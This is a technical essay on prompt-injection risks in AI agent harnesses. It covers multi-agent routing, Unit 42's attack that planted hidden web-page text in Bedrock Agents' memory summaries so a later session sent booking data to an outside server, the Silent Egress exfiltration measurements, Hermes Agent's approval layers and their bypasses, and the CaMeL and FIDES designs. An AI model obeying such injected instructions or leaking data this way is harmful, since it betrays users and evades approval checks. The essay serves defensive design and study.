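A router needs no tools. It returns an agent's name, and the harness gives the task to that agent, which uses its own tools and permissions. The router therefore needs only the last of the four parts of authority, the decisions that its output determines, but it can use the other three through the agent it picks.

The timing of the choice matters too. In the coding session described at the start, the router read only the user's message, before the agent had opened any web page or file. In ServiceNow's case, the Orchestrator chose the second agent after the first had read the ticket, so whoever wrote the ticket could influence the choice. A harness could use the user's request to decide at the start of a task which agents can receive work, and require approval to add others later.

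A fixed list of agent names does not limit what the chosen agent is told to do. Labels are safer in this respect, because a label on a bug report carries no further instructions. The record-management agent was dangerous because its task came from the ticket's description, and it would have been harmless if its task had been to set the ticket's category.

PraisonAI, another agent framework, by default limits an agent that receives a handoff to the tools it shares with the sender. This would have blocked the copying in Costello's test, because the categorising agent had no tool for updating tickets. But the restriction defeats the purpose of many handoffs. In the shop, the refunds agent could issue a refund only if the reception and orders agents also had the refund tool, and giving them that tool would be over-inheritance. PraisonAI lets developers turn the restriction off, and those with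 specialised agents will probably have to.

A limit based on the user's request would fit routing better than one based on the sender's tools. An administrator who asks an agent to categorise a ticket has authorised reading that ticket and setting its category, whichever agents do the work. The harness could apply that limit to every agent the router picks, much as OpenClaw now applies a parent's sandbox to the sessions it starts. The record-management agent could then set the category, but it would need the administrator's approval to open the restricted ticket.

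## Amazon Bedrock Agents: session summaries that later calls obey

In ServiceNow's case, a stranger's text moved from one agent to another within a single task. A session summary can carry such text into a new session days after the first one ended.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers language models through a service called Bedrock. In its agent harness, Bedrock Agents, a developer supplies instructions and tools, and AWS builds the prompts and runs the main loop. In *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, Royce Lu and Jay Chen used a web page to plant an instruction in a Bedrock agent's memory. The call that summarized the session copied the instruction into its summary, and the agent followed it in a later session.

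According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS renamed the product Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing agents still run, and AWS has set no end date for them.

### What the summarizing call reads and where its output goes

Memory is off until a developer enables it. AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory* and Unit 42's report describe how it then works:

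1. A session ends when the application closes it or when the user has been idle for a set time.
2. The harness calls a model in the background to summarize the session. The prompt contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls with their results, and any earlier summaries.
3. The harness stores the summary under a memory ID, which should be different for each user.
4. When the same user starts another session, the harness adds the stored summaries to the main loop's prompt.

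AWS's *Enable agent memory* gives the default storage period as 30 days, which a developer can extend to 365.

By default, the summaries go into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Unit 42 points out that models often give the system prompt priority over what the user writes.

The default template for the summarizing call asks for at least two topics, the user's goals and the agent's actions. It also includes an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation. This instruction helps an agent remember details such as a user's seat preference, but it discourages the model from leaving out text that came from a third party.

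### How a web page reached the system prompt

Lu and Chen built a travel assistant that could book, look up and cancel trips, and read websites. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with AWS's default templates. A user gave it the address of a page that listed national parks and their nearest airports. The page also contained text, hidden from human visitors, that targeted the summarizing call rather than the main loop.

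The assistant answered the user's question normally. After the session ended, the summarizing call copied the hidden instruction into the summary under an invented topic. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and, without the user seeing it, sent its details to an outside server through its tool for reading websites.

The text's apparent author changed along the way:

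| Stage | Where the text was | Whose words it appeared to be |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the page | A tool result | The website's |
| The summarizing call runs | A tool result inside the conversation | Partly AWS's, because the model mistook some of it for the template |
| The harness stores the summary | A topic labelled as a goal | The user's, or the session's in general |
| A later session starts | The system prompt | The developer's |

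The summarizing call needed no tools for this. The main loop of a later session sent the data using its own tool, and nothing in that session showed that part of the prompt came from a website.

The template uses fixed markers to separate the conversation from AWS's instructions, and the harness made the model's mistake more likely by not neutralising imitations of those markers in the page. It could have neutralised them, or used a new random marker for each request, as AWS recommends elsewhere for untrusted text. With either fix, the summary would still go into the system prompt.

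The report demonstrates the path with one model and gives no success rate. Lu and Chen do not consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock, because prompt injection affects agents in general. That is a fair description of the summarizer's mistake, but AWS chose where to put the summary in the later prompt.

### What Amazon's protections cover

Amazon's representatives told Unit 42 that the problem is easy to mitigate. They pointed to Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for text going to and from a model, including one for prompt attacks. Lu and Chen, who had left Guardrails off, agree that the built-in protections can mitigate the attack, but they report no test with those protections on.

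Switching Guardrails on may not be enough. According to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guardrail attached to an agent checks the user's message and the agent's final answer, but not a tool's inputs or outputs. In Unit 42's test, the user's message contained an ordinary-looking address, the hidden text arrived in a tool result, and the answers looked normal.

| Protection | What it covers | Likely effect in Unit 42's test |
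|---|---|---|
| Guardrail attached to the agent | The user's message and the final answer | Misses the hidden text |
| Pre-processing prompt, in which a model judges whether input is safe | The user's message | Misses the hidden text |
| Guardrail that the developer adds to the web tool | The page's text | Can block the page before any model reads it |
| User confirmation | A proposed tool call | Can stop the data leaving, if the web tool requires approval |
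| List of permitted websites | Addresses the web tool may contact | Can block the page and the outside server |
| Logs | Prompts, responses and tool use | Help an investigator afterwards |

Amazon's answer is therefore convincing only if developers themselves extend the guardrail to tool results, and even then the filter has to recognise the attack. User confirmation has a different weakness, which is that developers may not require it for web requests. AWS recommends it especially for actions that change data, and a developer could easily classify reading a website as harmless, even though the request can send data out in the URL.

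AWS also recommends plan-verify-execute, in which the model writes a plan before it uses any tools and the harness blocks actions that are not in the plan. This would help if an instruction arrived in a tool result during the same session. A planning call that reads memory also needs protection from the memory's contents. The method would probably fail in the later session of Unit 42's test, where the instruction was in the system prompt from the start and the agent's plan included it.

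AgentCore, which AWS recommends as a replacement, has memory on by default in its managed harness. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns developers to check tool results and memory consolidation (summarizing or merging stored records) as well as user input. AWS advises running Guardrails before the harness stores anything and again before consolidation. This addresses the path in Unit 42's test, but developers still have to add the checks themselves. AWS made that somewhat easier in June 2026 with an API for running individual filters at any point in an agent's loop (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026).

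### Link previews that the harness fetches

Unit 42 showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured this for link previews. Many chat programs fetch a page when someone mentions its address, then show its title and a short extract. If an agent's harness does the same, the extract enters the model's prompt even though the model didn't request it.

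Lan and colleagues built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The user always asked it to summarize a page. The harness fetched the page and added its title, description, text and links to the prompt, cutting each field to 500 characters. The prompt also contained made-up sensitive data, and the agent had a tool for making web requests. Each test page contained an instruction to send the data to a server the researchers controlled.

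The researchers tested four positions for the instruction, pages reached directly or through a redirect, and data sent whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted their server in 423 runs (88%), including 238 of the 240 with whole data and 185 of the 240 with split data. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

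In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. A guardrail that checks only that answer would miss those attacks.

The researchers then tried defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

- An instruction to treat web content as data reduced the number of successful attacks from 30 to 20.
- Markers around the untrusted text made no difference by themselves, and 17 attacks succeeded when the researchers combined them with the instruction.
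- A list of permitted websites stopped all 30, although the model attempted the request every time.

The list of permitted sites worked because the harness enforced it when the model requested the tool. It would be less effective if an attacker controlled a page on one of those sites.

Filters that scanned outgoing requests for secrets also let nothing through, but that result is harder to interpret because the model attempted far fewer requests with these filters on, even though the paper describes no way for information about them to reach the model.

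The researchers chose conditions that favoured the attacker, with one small model, a minimal system prompt and the sensitive data in plain view, so the 88% figure is not an estimate for agents in general. The experiment is good evidence that a harness can create a serious risk by automatically adding a stranger's text to a prompt. It doesn't measure how often such text survives a summary, because the harness truncated the page instead of making a model call to summarize it.

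### Records for text that moves between contexts

An investigator looking at Unit 42's later session would find a request to an outside server and an instruction in the system prompt that seemed to authorise it. To trace that instruction back to the web page, they would need a record connecting the prompt to the summary and the summary to the earlier session.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that a harness keep a record whenever it moves an agent's state from one place to another. The paper identifies eight points where this happens, including reading a tool result, compressing the history, writing to memory and loading memory into a prompt. At each point, the harness would record the sources of the text, their trust level, and which pieces of input went into which output. Each record would include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that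 later tampering would be detectable. The agent would not be able to edit the records.

In the travel example, the harness would mark the page as untrusted when the web tool returned it. The summary's record would list the page as an input, and the later session's record would list the summary, so an investigator could trace the session back to the page. More usefully, ordinary code could read the label before the later session began and keep the summary out of the system prompt.

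Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to attach the origin label when a tool returns its result, because whoever writes a page could forge any statement of origin in its text.

They tested a small implementation on 240 multi-step runs and inserted a fault into half of them, such as a false claim of origin, a lost user restriction or a memory that had gained authority. The full records revealed 118 of the 120 faults, with no false alarms. Checks that needed no model call caught 110. A log of tool calls alone, which is what many harnesses keep, revealed only 20.

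In 98.3% of the faulty runs, the records also identified the step that caused the fault. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share fell to 48.3%. The checks that needed no model call typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond each, so speed is not a good reason to omit them.

These results show that the records contain the right information for the faults Shah and Kathrotia had in mind. They are weaker evidence about real attacks because the same researchers designed the records and chose the faults. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live systems.

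### Faithful summaries of pages that contain instructions

A better summarizer would not fully solve the problem, because a faithful summary of a page with instructions will include them. The summarizer can't leave out all instructions either, because in the coding session described at the start, the migration page consists largely of instructions, and the user wants the agent to follow most of them.

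A good summary would name the source of a recommendation, for example "the migration page recommends deleting old test files". But the attribution is only text, like the marker OpenClaw adds to forwarded messages, so the model may still act on the recommendation, especially if the summary is in the system prompt.

The attribution can also disappear when another call summarizes the summary. Bedrock's template includes earlier summaries, so an instruction could pass from an old summary into a new one and outlast the old one's storage period. The template also calls for every detail of the agent's actions. The travel assistant sent out the booking details in one session, and an accurate summary of that session would record this as something the assistant had done for the user. In the next session, the assistant could then treat it as normal practice.

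### Labels, position and form

One remedy is to store the source's label with the summary but separately from its text, as OpenClaw now does for messages between sessions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a supporting benchmark by Zhan and colleagues. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, consolidation kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

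Labeling a summary is difficult because it mixes sources. If it takes the label of its least trusted input, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including the user's own preferences. An agent that reads the web every day would soon have no trusted memory, and a harness that required approval for each use of untrusted memory would request it constantly. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Separate summaries are simpler to enforce because the harness controls what goes into each call and can assign the labels without a model. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs, carry labels through model output more systematically.

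Another remedy is to place summaries below the user's instructions in the prompt, for example in a message that the harness marks as background information. This change is easy to make and would correct the most obvious mistake in Bedrock's design, which gave text from a website the same authority as the developer's instructions. But it still relies on the model to give summaries less weight than the user's instructions. Neither Unit 42 nor Shah and Kathrotia tested this remedy. Lan and colleagues' results with instructions and markers suggest that a small model, at least, would often ignore the difference.

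A harness can also restrict the summary to fixed fields. The travel assistant could store a home airport, a seat preference and a list of booking numbers. Ordinary code would check each value and discard everything else, so the summary would have no place for an instruction to send data to a server. A hostile page might still change the home airport, but the user would probably notice that when booking.

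AWS lets developers replace the code that reads the summarizing call's output. A simple replacement that accepted only the two standard topics would have discarded the invented topic in Unit 42's test. An attacker could still target one of those two topics if they contained free text.

The harness could also leave tool results out of the summarizing call's input. Neither of the two standard topics requires the text of a web page, since the user's goals come from the user's messages and the agent's actions come from its tool calls. This would remove the direct path from the page to the summary, but some of the page's content could still get through in the agent's replies, and the assistant would remember less about what it had read.

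Fixed fields are the best choice for a travel assistant because the developer can predict most of what is worth remembering. They would not work for compaction in a coding agent such as OpenCode, because the main loop needs a free-text account of unfinished work. A coding agent's harness should keep the user's instructions word for word, summarize outside material separately and still labeled as such, and have the dispatcher check any tool call that could send data out or change files.

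## Hermes Agent: auxiliary models that approve commands

An approval model affects an agent's actions more directly than the summarizing call in Bedrock Agents, which could affect a later session only through the text it wrote. The harness runs or blocks a command according to the approval model's answer. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has an approval model switched on by default. People use Hermes Agent from a terminal, a desktop app or a chat service.

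Hermes also makes its auxiliary calls unusually visible. Its documentation lists them by name, and users can set a separate model, provider and key for most of them.

### What the auxiliary tasks read and decide

The table combines the tasks in Nous Research's *Configuring Models* and *Fallback Providers* with a task for spoken replies from the company's configuration reference. Some of the descriptions are only a few words long, so parts of the middle column are inferred from the task's purpose.

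| Task | What it reads | What its output decides |
|---|---|---|
| Title generation | The first exchange of a session | The session's name |
| Compression | The older part of a conversation | What the main model still knows about it |
| Vision | Images and browser screenshots | What the main model learns about them |
| Approval | A command that Hermes has flagged as dangerous | Whether the command runs |
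| MCP | Requests involving tools from MCP servers | Which tool handles the request |
| Skills hub | A search for skills, which are saved instructions for a kind of task | Which skills match |
| Speech tags | A reply that Hermes will read aloud | How the voice delivers it |
| Triage specifier | A one-line task on a task board | The full specification of the task |
| Kanban decomposer | A task on the same board | The smaller tasks that specialist agents receive |
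| Profile describer | An agent's profile | The profile's description |
| Curator | Records of how the agent uses its skills | The findings of a skills review |

The two board tasks need care because they write instructions that other agents carry out. If someone pastes a stranger's bug report onto the board, the specifier may turn it into a specification that looks as if the user wrote it.

*Configuring Models* also lists a slot for summarizing web pages, but according to the configuration reference, Hermes no longer uses a model for this. Ordinary code shortens long pages and saves the full text so the agent can read the rest if needed. The main model now directly reads text written by a stranger, but that text arrives as a tool result from a known address rather than as another model's summary.

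A few background jobs make more than one model call. The `/review` command starts a full agent. A background review on the main model receives the whole conversation with the same tool definitions, so that the provider can reuse its cached computation. As with compaction in OpenCode, the risk depends on which of that run's tool requests the dispatcher accepts.

### Sending a conversation to a second provider

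By default, every auxiliary task uses the main model. Earlier versions of Hermes sent some users' auxiliary calls to a cheaper model, and Nous Research changed this because it surprised people. A user who configures nothing now has one provider to consider.

Users can save money by changing it. According to *Configuring Models*, a fast chat model can compress a conversation for a fiftieth of the cost of an expensive reasoning model. Suppose a user talks to a Claude model directly through Anthropic, and assigns titles and compression to a Google model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Two more companies, OpenRouter and Google, then receive the first exchange through the title call and most of the session, including file contents and command output, through the compression call.

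Hermes limits the damage by removing text that looks like a key, token or password from tool output before it enters the conversation. This might remove the database password in the coding session described at the start, but it would not remove customer names or unreleased source code.

Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* says that model requests go only to the provider the user configures. That is accurate only if "provider" includes the ones set for every auxiliary task and fallback, so a company that has approved one provider needs to check all of those settings.

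OpenRouter can pass a request to any of several hosting companies, and users can set preferences about which ones it uses. Hermes does not apply the main agent's preferences to auxiliary calls, even when a task uses the main agent's provider. A user who excludes a hosting company from the main loop must therefore repeat the exclusion for each auxiliary task, or the compression call may send that company the whole conversation. Nous Research's documentation says this is intentional because each task is independent, but a user would have little reason to suspect it.

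If a user points a task at a custom address without setting a key for it, Hermes uses the user's OpenAI key, so whoever runs that address receives the key. Hermes avoids this mistake for model aliases, the short names users can give to models. It chooses the key based on the alias's address and never reuses the previously active provider's key.

### What happens when a provider fails

A fallback can also send data to a different provider. The order in which providers are tried depends on how the user has set up the task, according to *Fallback Providers*. A capacity error here means an exhausted quota, an unpaid bill or a failed connection.

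| Setting and problem | What Hermes tries next | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `auto`, with a main provider chosen; main model unavailable | The task's own fallback list, then the main agent's list | Skips the task and logs a warning |
| `auto`, with no main provider chosen | A built-in list of providers for which the user has credentials | Gives up |
| A named provider; capacity error | The task's own list, then the main model | Reports the error |
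| A named provider; rejected credentials | The task's own list only | Reports the error |

Once a main provider is chosen, Hermes does not try other accounts just because the user is logged into them. Nous Research says this is so that an expired login with one company does not lead to charges from another. The rule also protects data, since Hermes sends the conversation only to providers the user has listed.

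The third row is less protective. For example, a user might run a vision model on their own computer so that screenshots never leave it. If the connection to that model fails and the task has no fallback list, Hermes tries the main model, which may belong to a cloud provider. This user would want the task to fail instead, but Hermes has no documented setting for that.

The documentation is also inconsistent about missing keys. A troubleshooting note in *Configuring Models* says that a task assigned to a provider without a key falls back to OpenRouter, but *Fallback Providers* gives a different order. Until Nous Research resolves this, anyone with strict data rules should check the log for warnings.

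Hermes can skip a title without harm, but if no provider can write the compression summary, it drops the middle of the conversation and carries on. If the user wrote "don't touch the old tests" in one of the dropped messages, that instruction is no longer in the main model's context. That is a good reason to put firm limits in the permission policy, where compression can't remove them.

### One command through the approval layers

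Hermes has three approval modes. `manual` sends every flagged command to a person, `off` skips the prompts, and `smart`, the default, uses the approval model. An earlier version of the documentation, hosted by Mintlify, lists `manual` as the default and describes smart mode as inspired by Codex's reviewer.

In the coding session, a stranger's migration page advised readers to delete their old test files. Suppose the main model follows that advice and proposes `rm -r tests/old`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Nous Research's *Security* describes the layers the command goes through in smart mode:

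1. Hermes compares the command with a fixed blocklist of catastrophic actions, such as erasing the whole disk. The command is not on the list.
2. Hermes compares it with the user's deny rules. This user has blocked only forced Git pushes, so the command passes.
3. Hermes looks for dangerous patterns. A recursive delete is one of them, so Hermes flags the command.
4. The approval model judges the flagged command. If it approves, the command runs. If it denies, Hermes blocks the command without asking anyone.
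5. If the model is uncertain, Hermes asks the user. The user has 300 seconds to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.

The approval model can't override the blocklist or the user's deny rules, because Hermes applies both before the model sees the command. Both still apply when approvals are turned off. In August 2026, developers from the rival project OpenClaw reviewed Hermes's source code and found the same order for commands that can reach the host machine. Hermes also refuses commands that would stop its own messaging server from inside, even if a model or person has approved them.

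The approval model can override only the pattern check. It is there because the check flags many harmless commands. Nous Research gives the example of a one-line Python script that prints "hello".

The pattern check also determines which commands reach the approval model, so even an excellent model has no effect on a command that the check doesn't flag. In the coding session, installing a newer version of the date library needed approval. An ordinary package installation matches none of the patterns that Nous Research lists, so Hermes would probably run it without consulting a model or a person, even though installing a package can run code written by a stranger.

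Users can also bypass the approval model by answering "always" to a prompt, which adds the command's pattern to a permanent list. Hermes then runs matching commands without asking, including in scheduled jobs. Someone who chooses "always" for a recursive delete while watching the screen may therefore also authorise unattended deletions later. If the user removes the entry, a session already running may keep the permission until Hermes restarts.

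Both the blocklist and the deny rules match the text of a command. Nous Research warns that they are not a sandbox, because a script can do the same thing as a blocked command without containing the matching words. It describes the deny rules as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends an isolated machine or container for real containment.

### Containers, unattended runs and delegated tasks

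When commands run in a container, Hermes skips the pattern check, so neither the approval model nor a person reviews them. The user's deny rules still apply. Nous Research reasons that a destructive command in a container can't harm the host.

This is sensible for deleting files but not for everything an agent does. Users can forward credentials into the container, such as a GitHub token, and the container has network access unless they turn it off. The container can't protect a shared repository from being overwritten, because the repository is on GitHub's servers. Folders shared from the host also need the ordinary checks, because changes to them affect the host. According to Nous Research's *Configuration*, subagents by default use the same Docker container as their parent, so a credential meant for one task is available to the others. A user who forwards a credential should write a deny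 rule for the most harmful action it permits, and preferably limit the credential's permissions.

Unattended runs have no person to decide uncertain cases. By default, Hermes blocks a command that would need approval in a scheduled job, a single-question session or a session started by another program, and the agent has to find another way. An administrator can switch any of these to "approve", which allows every command that the blocklist and deny rules don't block. According to OpenClaw's August review, some other unattended runs could still approve commands automatically. Nous Research's current documentation describes a separate setting for programs that call Hermes over the web, which blocks these commands by default and may cover some of those runs.

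Hermes treats delegated tasks differently from the main session mainly when the agent writes a script. A script can delete files directly, without a shell command for Hermes to check, so Hermes can require approval of the whole script before it starts. In a local session, Hermes skips this approval if the user typed the current request and someone who can approve commands is present. This exemption does not apply to a subagent, a background task or a message that a plugin inserted.

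This is a rare case in which a spawned session gets less freedom than its parent by default. The rule depends on facts the harness can determine itself: who submitted the request and whether anyone is present. OpenClaw once lost this kind of information when it stored messages from other sessions as the user's.

The exemption depends only on who started the turn, not on what the model has read since. The user typed the request to fix the date bug, so a script that the main model writes after reading the migration page runs without a check on its direct file operations. Users concerned about such scripts can run them in a container with no credentials.

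### What other approval models see

School of DevOps' *Hermes Governance Reference* reproduces an approval prompt from Hermes. The prompt contains the command and the reason Hermes flagged it, but not the conversation, and the model must answer in one word. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval models in Codex and Claude Code, which receive much more information.

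| | Hermes Agent | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees besides the proposed action | The reason for the flag | The user's messages, the agent's messages and earlier commands | The user's messages and earlier commands |
| Whether it can inspect files | No | Yes, with a read-only tool | No |
| Possible answers | Approve, deny or refer to a person | Allow or block | Allow or block |

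Hermes's model therefore checks whether a command looks harmful, while the other two also check whether the user wanted it. If the user asks for a bug fix and the agent tries to run `rm -r tests/old`, Hermes's model could reasonably approve it as a routine deletion inside a project. The other models could detect that the user never mentioned deleting tests.

A reviewer that reads the conversation is easier to mislead. If the main model has followed an injected instruction, its messages may include a persuasive reason for the next command. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see those messages, so they can't influence its decision. Codex's reviewer does see them, so they can mislead it, but they can also explain why the agent is taking an unusual step.

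The file-reading tool involves a similar trade-off. A command such as `npm test` runs whatever the project has defined as its tests, so a reviewer can tell little from the name about what it will do. Codex's reviewer can open the test script and check, but someone else may have written that script and included text meant to influence the reviewer. On balance the tool seems worth having, because it is read-only and a reviewer that sees only the name has to guess.

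The harness also needs a rule for when the approval model fails. Hermes gives the call 30 seconds by default. According to School of DevOps, smart mode falls back to asking the person when the model is unavailable. Codex, as noted earlier, treats a late or malformed verdict as a refusal. He and colleagues do not describe what Claude Code does. The Hermes and Codex rules are both safe, since neither lets a command run because the reviewer failed to answer. For standing goals, Hermes uses a model to judge whether the agent has finished, and if that judge fails, the agent keeps working, by default for up to 20 further turns. This is reasonable because the judge grants no new permission and the turn limit stops the agent.

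During an outage, Hermes may also switch to a different model for approvals before it falls back to a person, because the approval task follows the same fallback order as the other tasks. A user who lists a free model as a fallback for titles and conversation probably isn't thinking about approvals. The approval task should have its own short fallback list, limited to models the user would trust to approve commands.

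### Whether a model should have this authority

The best argument for approval models is how people behave without them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts. They probably often do so without reading them. In Hermes, a tired user can also answer "always", which permits a whole class of commands in every future session. This grants far more permission than a model does when it approves one harmless command.

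Hermes now limits the auxiliary model's approval to the command it evaluated. In the version that School of DevOps describes, an approval lasted for the session, so approving one harmless deletion could have also allowed a later, harmful one.

Fewer prompts may also make people more careful with those that remain. The option to refer a command to a person is useful because the model doesn't have to guess. According to He and colleagues, the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code can only allow or block.

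The argument against letting a model approve commands is that its verdict grants authority based on text the harness may have mislabelled. The main model can only propose a command and the approval model can only answer, but together they can make it run, which resembles what capability security calls rights amplification. In August 2026, He and colleagues reported that such reviewers approved risky actions when a harness presented outside text as the user's. A better reviewer would not reliably fix this, because even correct reasoning would start from a false record of what the user had said.

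Hermes's approval model avoids this mistake because it isn't given the conversation, but that also means it has no record of what the user asked for. Its approval can therefore only mean that a command looks harmless, and harnesses should treat it that way. Where a command needs the user's actual consent, the harness should present to the reviewer as the user's words only what it recorded from the user itself, and should label anything from a subagent, summary or web page as such. Hermes already keeps part of this record, since it can determine whether a person typed the current request.

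*Configuring Models* recommends a cheap, fast model for approvals and calls an expensive one a waste. A small model answers sooner and is adequate for a Python script that prints "hello", but an attacker who controls the main model also controls the wording of the command that the approval model reads. An approval call reads only a few lines, so a cheap model saves little money, and that saving is hard to justify when the user already pays for a stronger model to do the main work.

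How much a user relies on the verdict should depend on whether they can undo the result. Hermes can save a snapshot of a project before a destructive command if the user has turned this feature on. If the model then wrongly approves `rm -r tests/old`, the user can restore the folder in a minute. A snapshot can't recall data that a command has sent to a stranger, or reverse a payment. For such actions, a deny rule or a person should make the final decision. Nous Research suggests `manual` mode on a work machine for anyone who wants to see every flagged command.

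## CaMeL and FIDES: auxiliary calls without tools and with labelled output

An approval model such as Hermes's judges a command only after the main model has read any text that may have prompted the command. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed keeping untrusted text away from the main model. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can have the controller show the summary to the user, but it never reads the summary itself.

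The quarantined call is an auxiliary call with very little authority. Claude Code's page-reading call partly follows this design, but its answer enters the main model's prompt as free text, which Willison's rule forbids. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it is hard to build, makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and fails if a later feature lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

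### How CaMeL runs a request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified a gap in this pattern and proposed a repair called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains the gap in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model may choose the right steps, but the quarantined model supplies details such as the address that should receive a file. Text in an email can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the privileged model can't detect the error because it never sees the address.

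CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any email, file or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address or a date.
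4. The interpreter tags every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value that the program derives from other values keeps a record of their sources.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

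Injected text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched any text. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. The tags and policies deal with the remaining problem of wrong details in the existing steps. The interpreter acts as a dispatcher, but has more information than most. Hermes's dispatcher can check what a command contains, and CaMeL's interpreter can also check where each argument came from.

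### Sending a file to an address in an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the March invoice to the address in Priya's latest email. The planning model might write this simplified program:

```
message = get_latest_email(sender="Priya")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does Priya give?",
                                message, type=EmailAddress)
invoice = get_file("march-invoice.pdf")
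send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

By the last line, the interpreter has three tagged values:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | An email from outside the company | The user and Priya |
| `address` | The quarantined model, working from `message` | The user and Priya |
| `invoice` | The user's own files | The user and the accounts team |

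The policy for `send_email` might allow the call if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses or already has permission to read the attachment. Here neither is true, so the harness shows the user the address and asks for approval. If text in the email had made the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the harness would have run the same check and shown the user that address. With the two-model pattern alone, the program would have sent the file to the stranger.

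This prompt is easier to answer well than most. The user has to decide whether one address is right, while Hermes's users have to judge whether a whole command is safe. The harness can also add that the address came from an email.

The design also limits who sees private data. The planning model's provider receives the request but not the email or the invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a smaller model, perhaps on the user's own computer, could do the quarantined work. Running it there would avoid sending the data to a second company, as some compression calls do with a whole conversation, but a smaller model may be easier to mislead about the address.

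### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the main model chooses one tool call at a time, but controls which tool results enter the model's context.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the harness or a model makes something new out of two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

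- For integrity, T combined with U gives U. A summary of the user's notes and a stranger's email is untrusted.
- For confidentiality, the readers of the result are those who could read both inputs. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

The conversation has labels too. Once a stranger's email enters the prompt, all later model output counts as untrusted, because the harness can't determine which part of the prompt influenced it. FIDES delays this by storing a tool result in a variable whenever the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, or to an isolated model that has no tools.

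Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if both its arguments and the decision to take it are trusted. A tool that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Developers can combine these policies or relax them for particular arguments. For example, a policy might require a message's recipient to be trusted but not its text.

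FIDES also lets the main model open a variable and read it, after which the conversation takes on the variable's label. CaMeL has no equivalent, which matters for tasks like the coding session described at the start, where the user wants the agent to follow a migration page. CaMeL's planning model would have to write the program without knowing what the page recommends. In FIDES, the main model could read the page, but the harness would treat its later decisions as untrusted. If the policy counted editing a file or installing a library as consequential, each of those actions would need approval.

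### Yes-or-no answers as an exception

Willison's 2023 proposal already let the controller pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model in one case, when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories and the controller checks that the answer is one of them. FIDES builds this exception into its labels by adding the data's type. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values lowest, then choices from a list, then free text.

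Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this without showing the emails to the main model:

1. The harness fetches the emails and stores them in a variable.
2. The isolated model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The main model reads that answer and decides to create an event.
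4. The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The harness creates the event from that variable.

The answer in step 2 is untrusted, but a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice among eight handlers carries three, too little to contain an instruction. A fixed list of labels makes issue sorting safer for the same reason.

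However, even a one-bit answer can have serious consequences, as when an approval model's verdict allows an agent to delete a folder. Small answers also add up, since twenty yes-or-no questions about one email can reveal twenty bits. A harness should therefore decide whether to grant this exception based on the action the answer would allow, and count how many answers it has let through from the same source.

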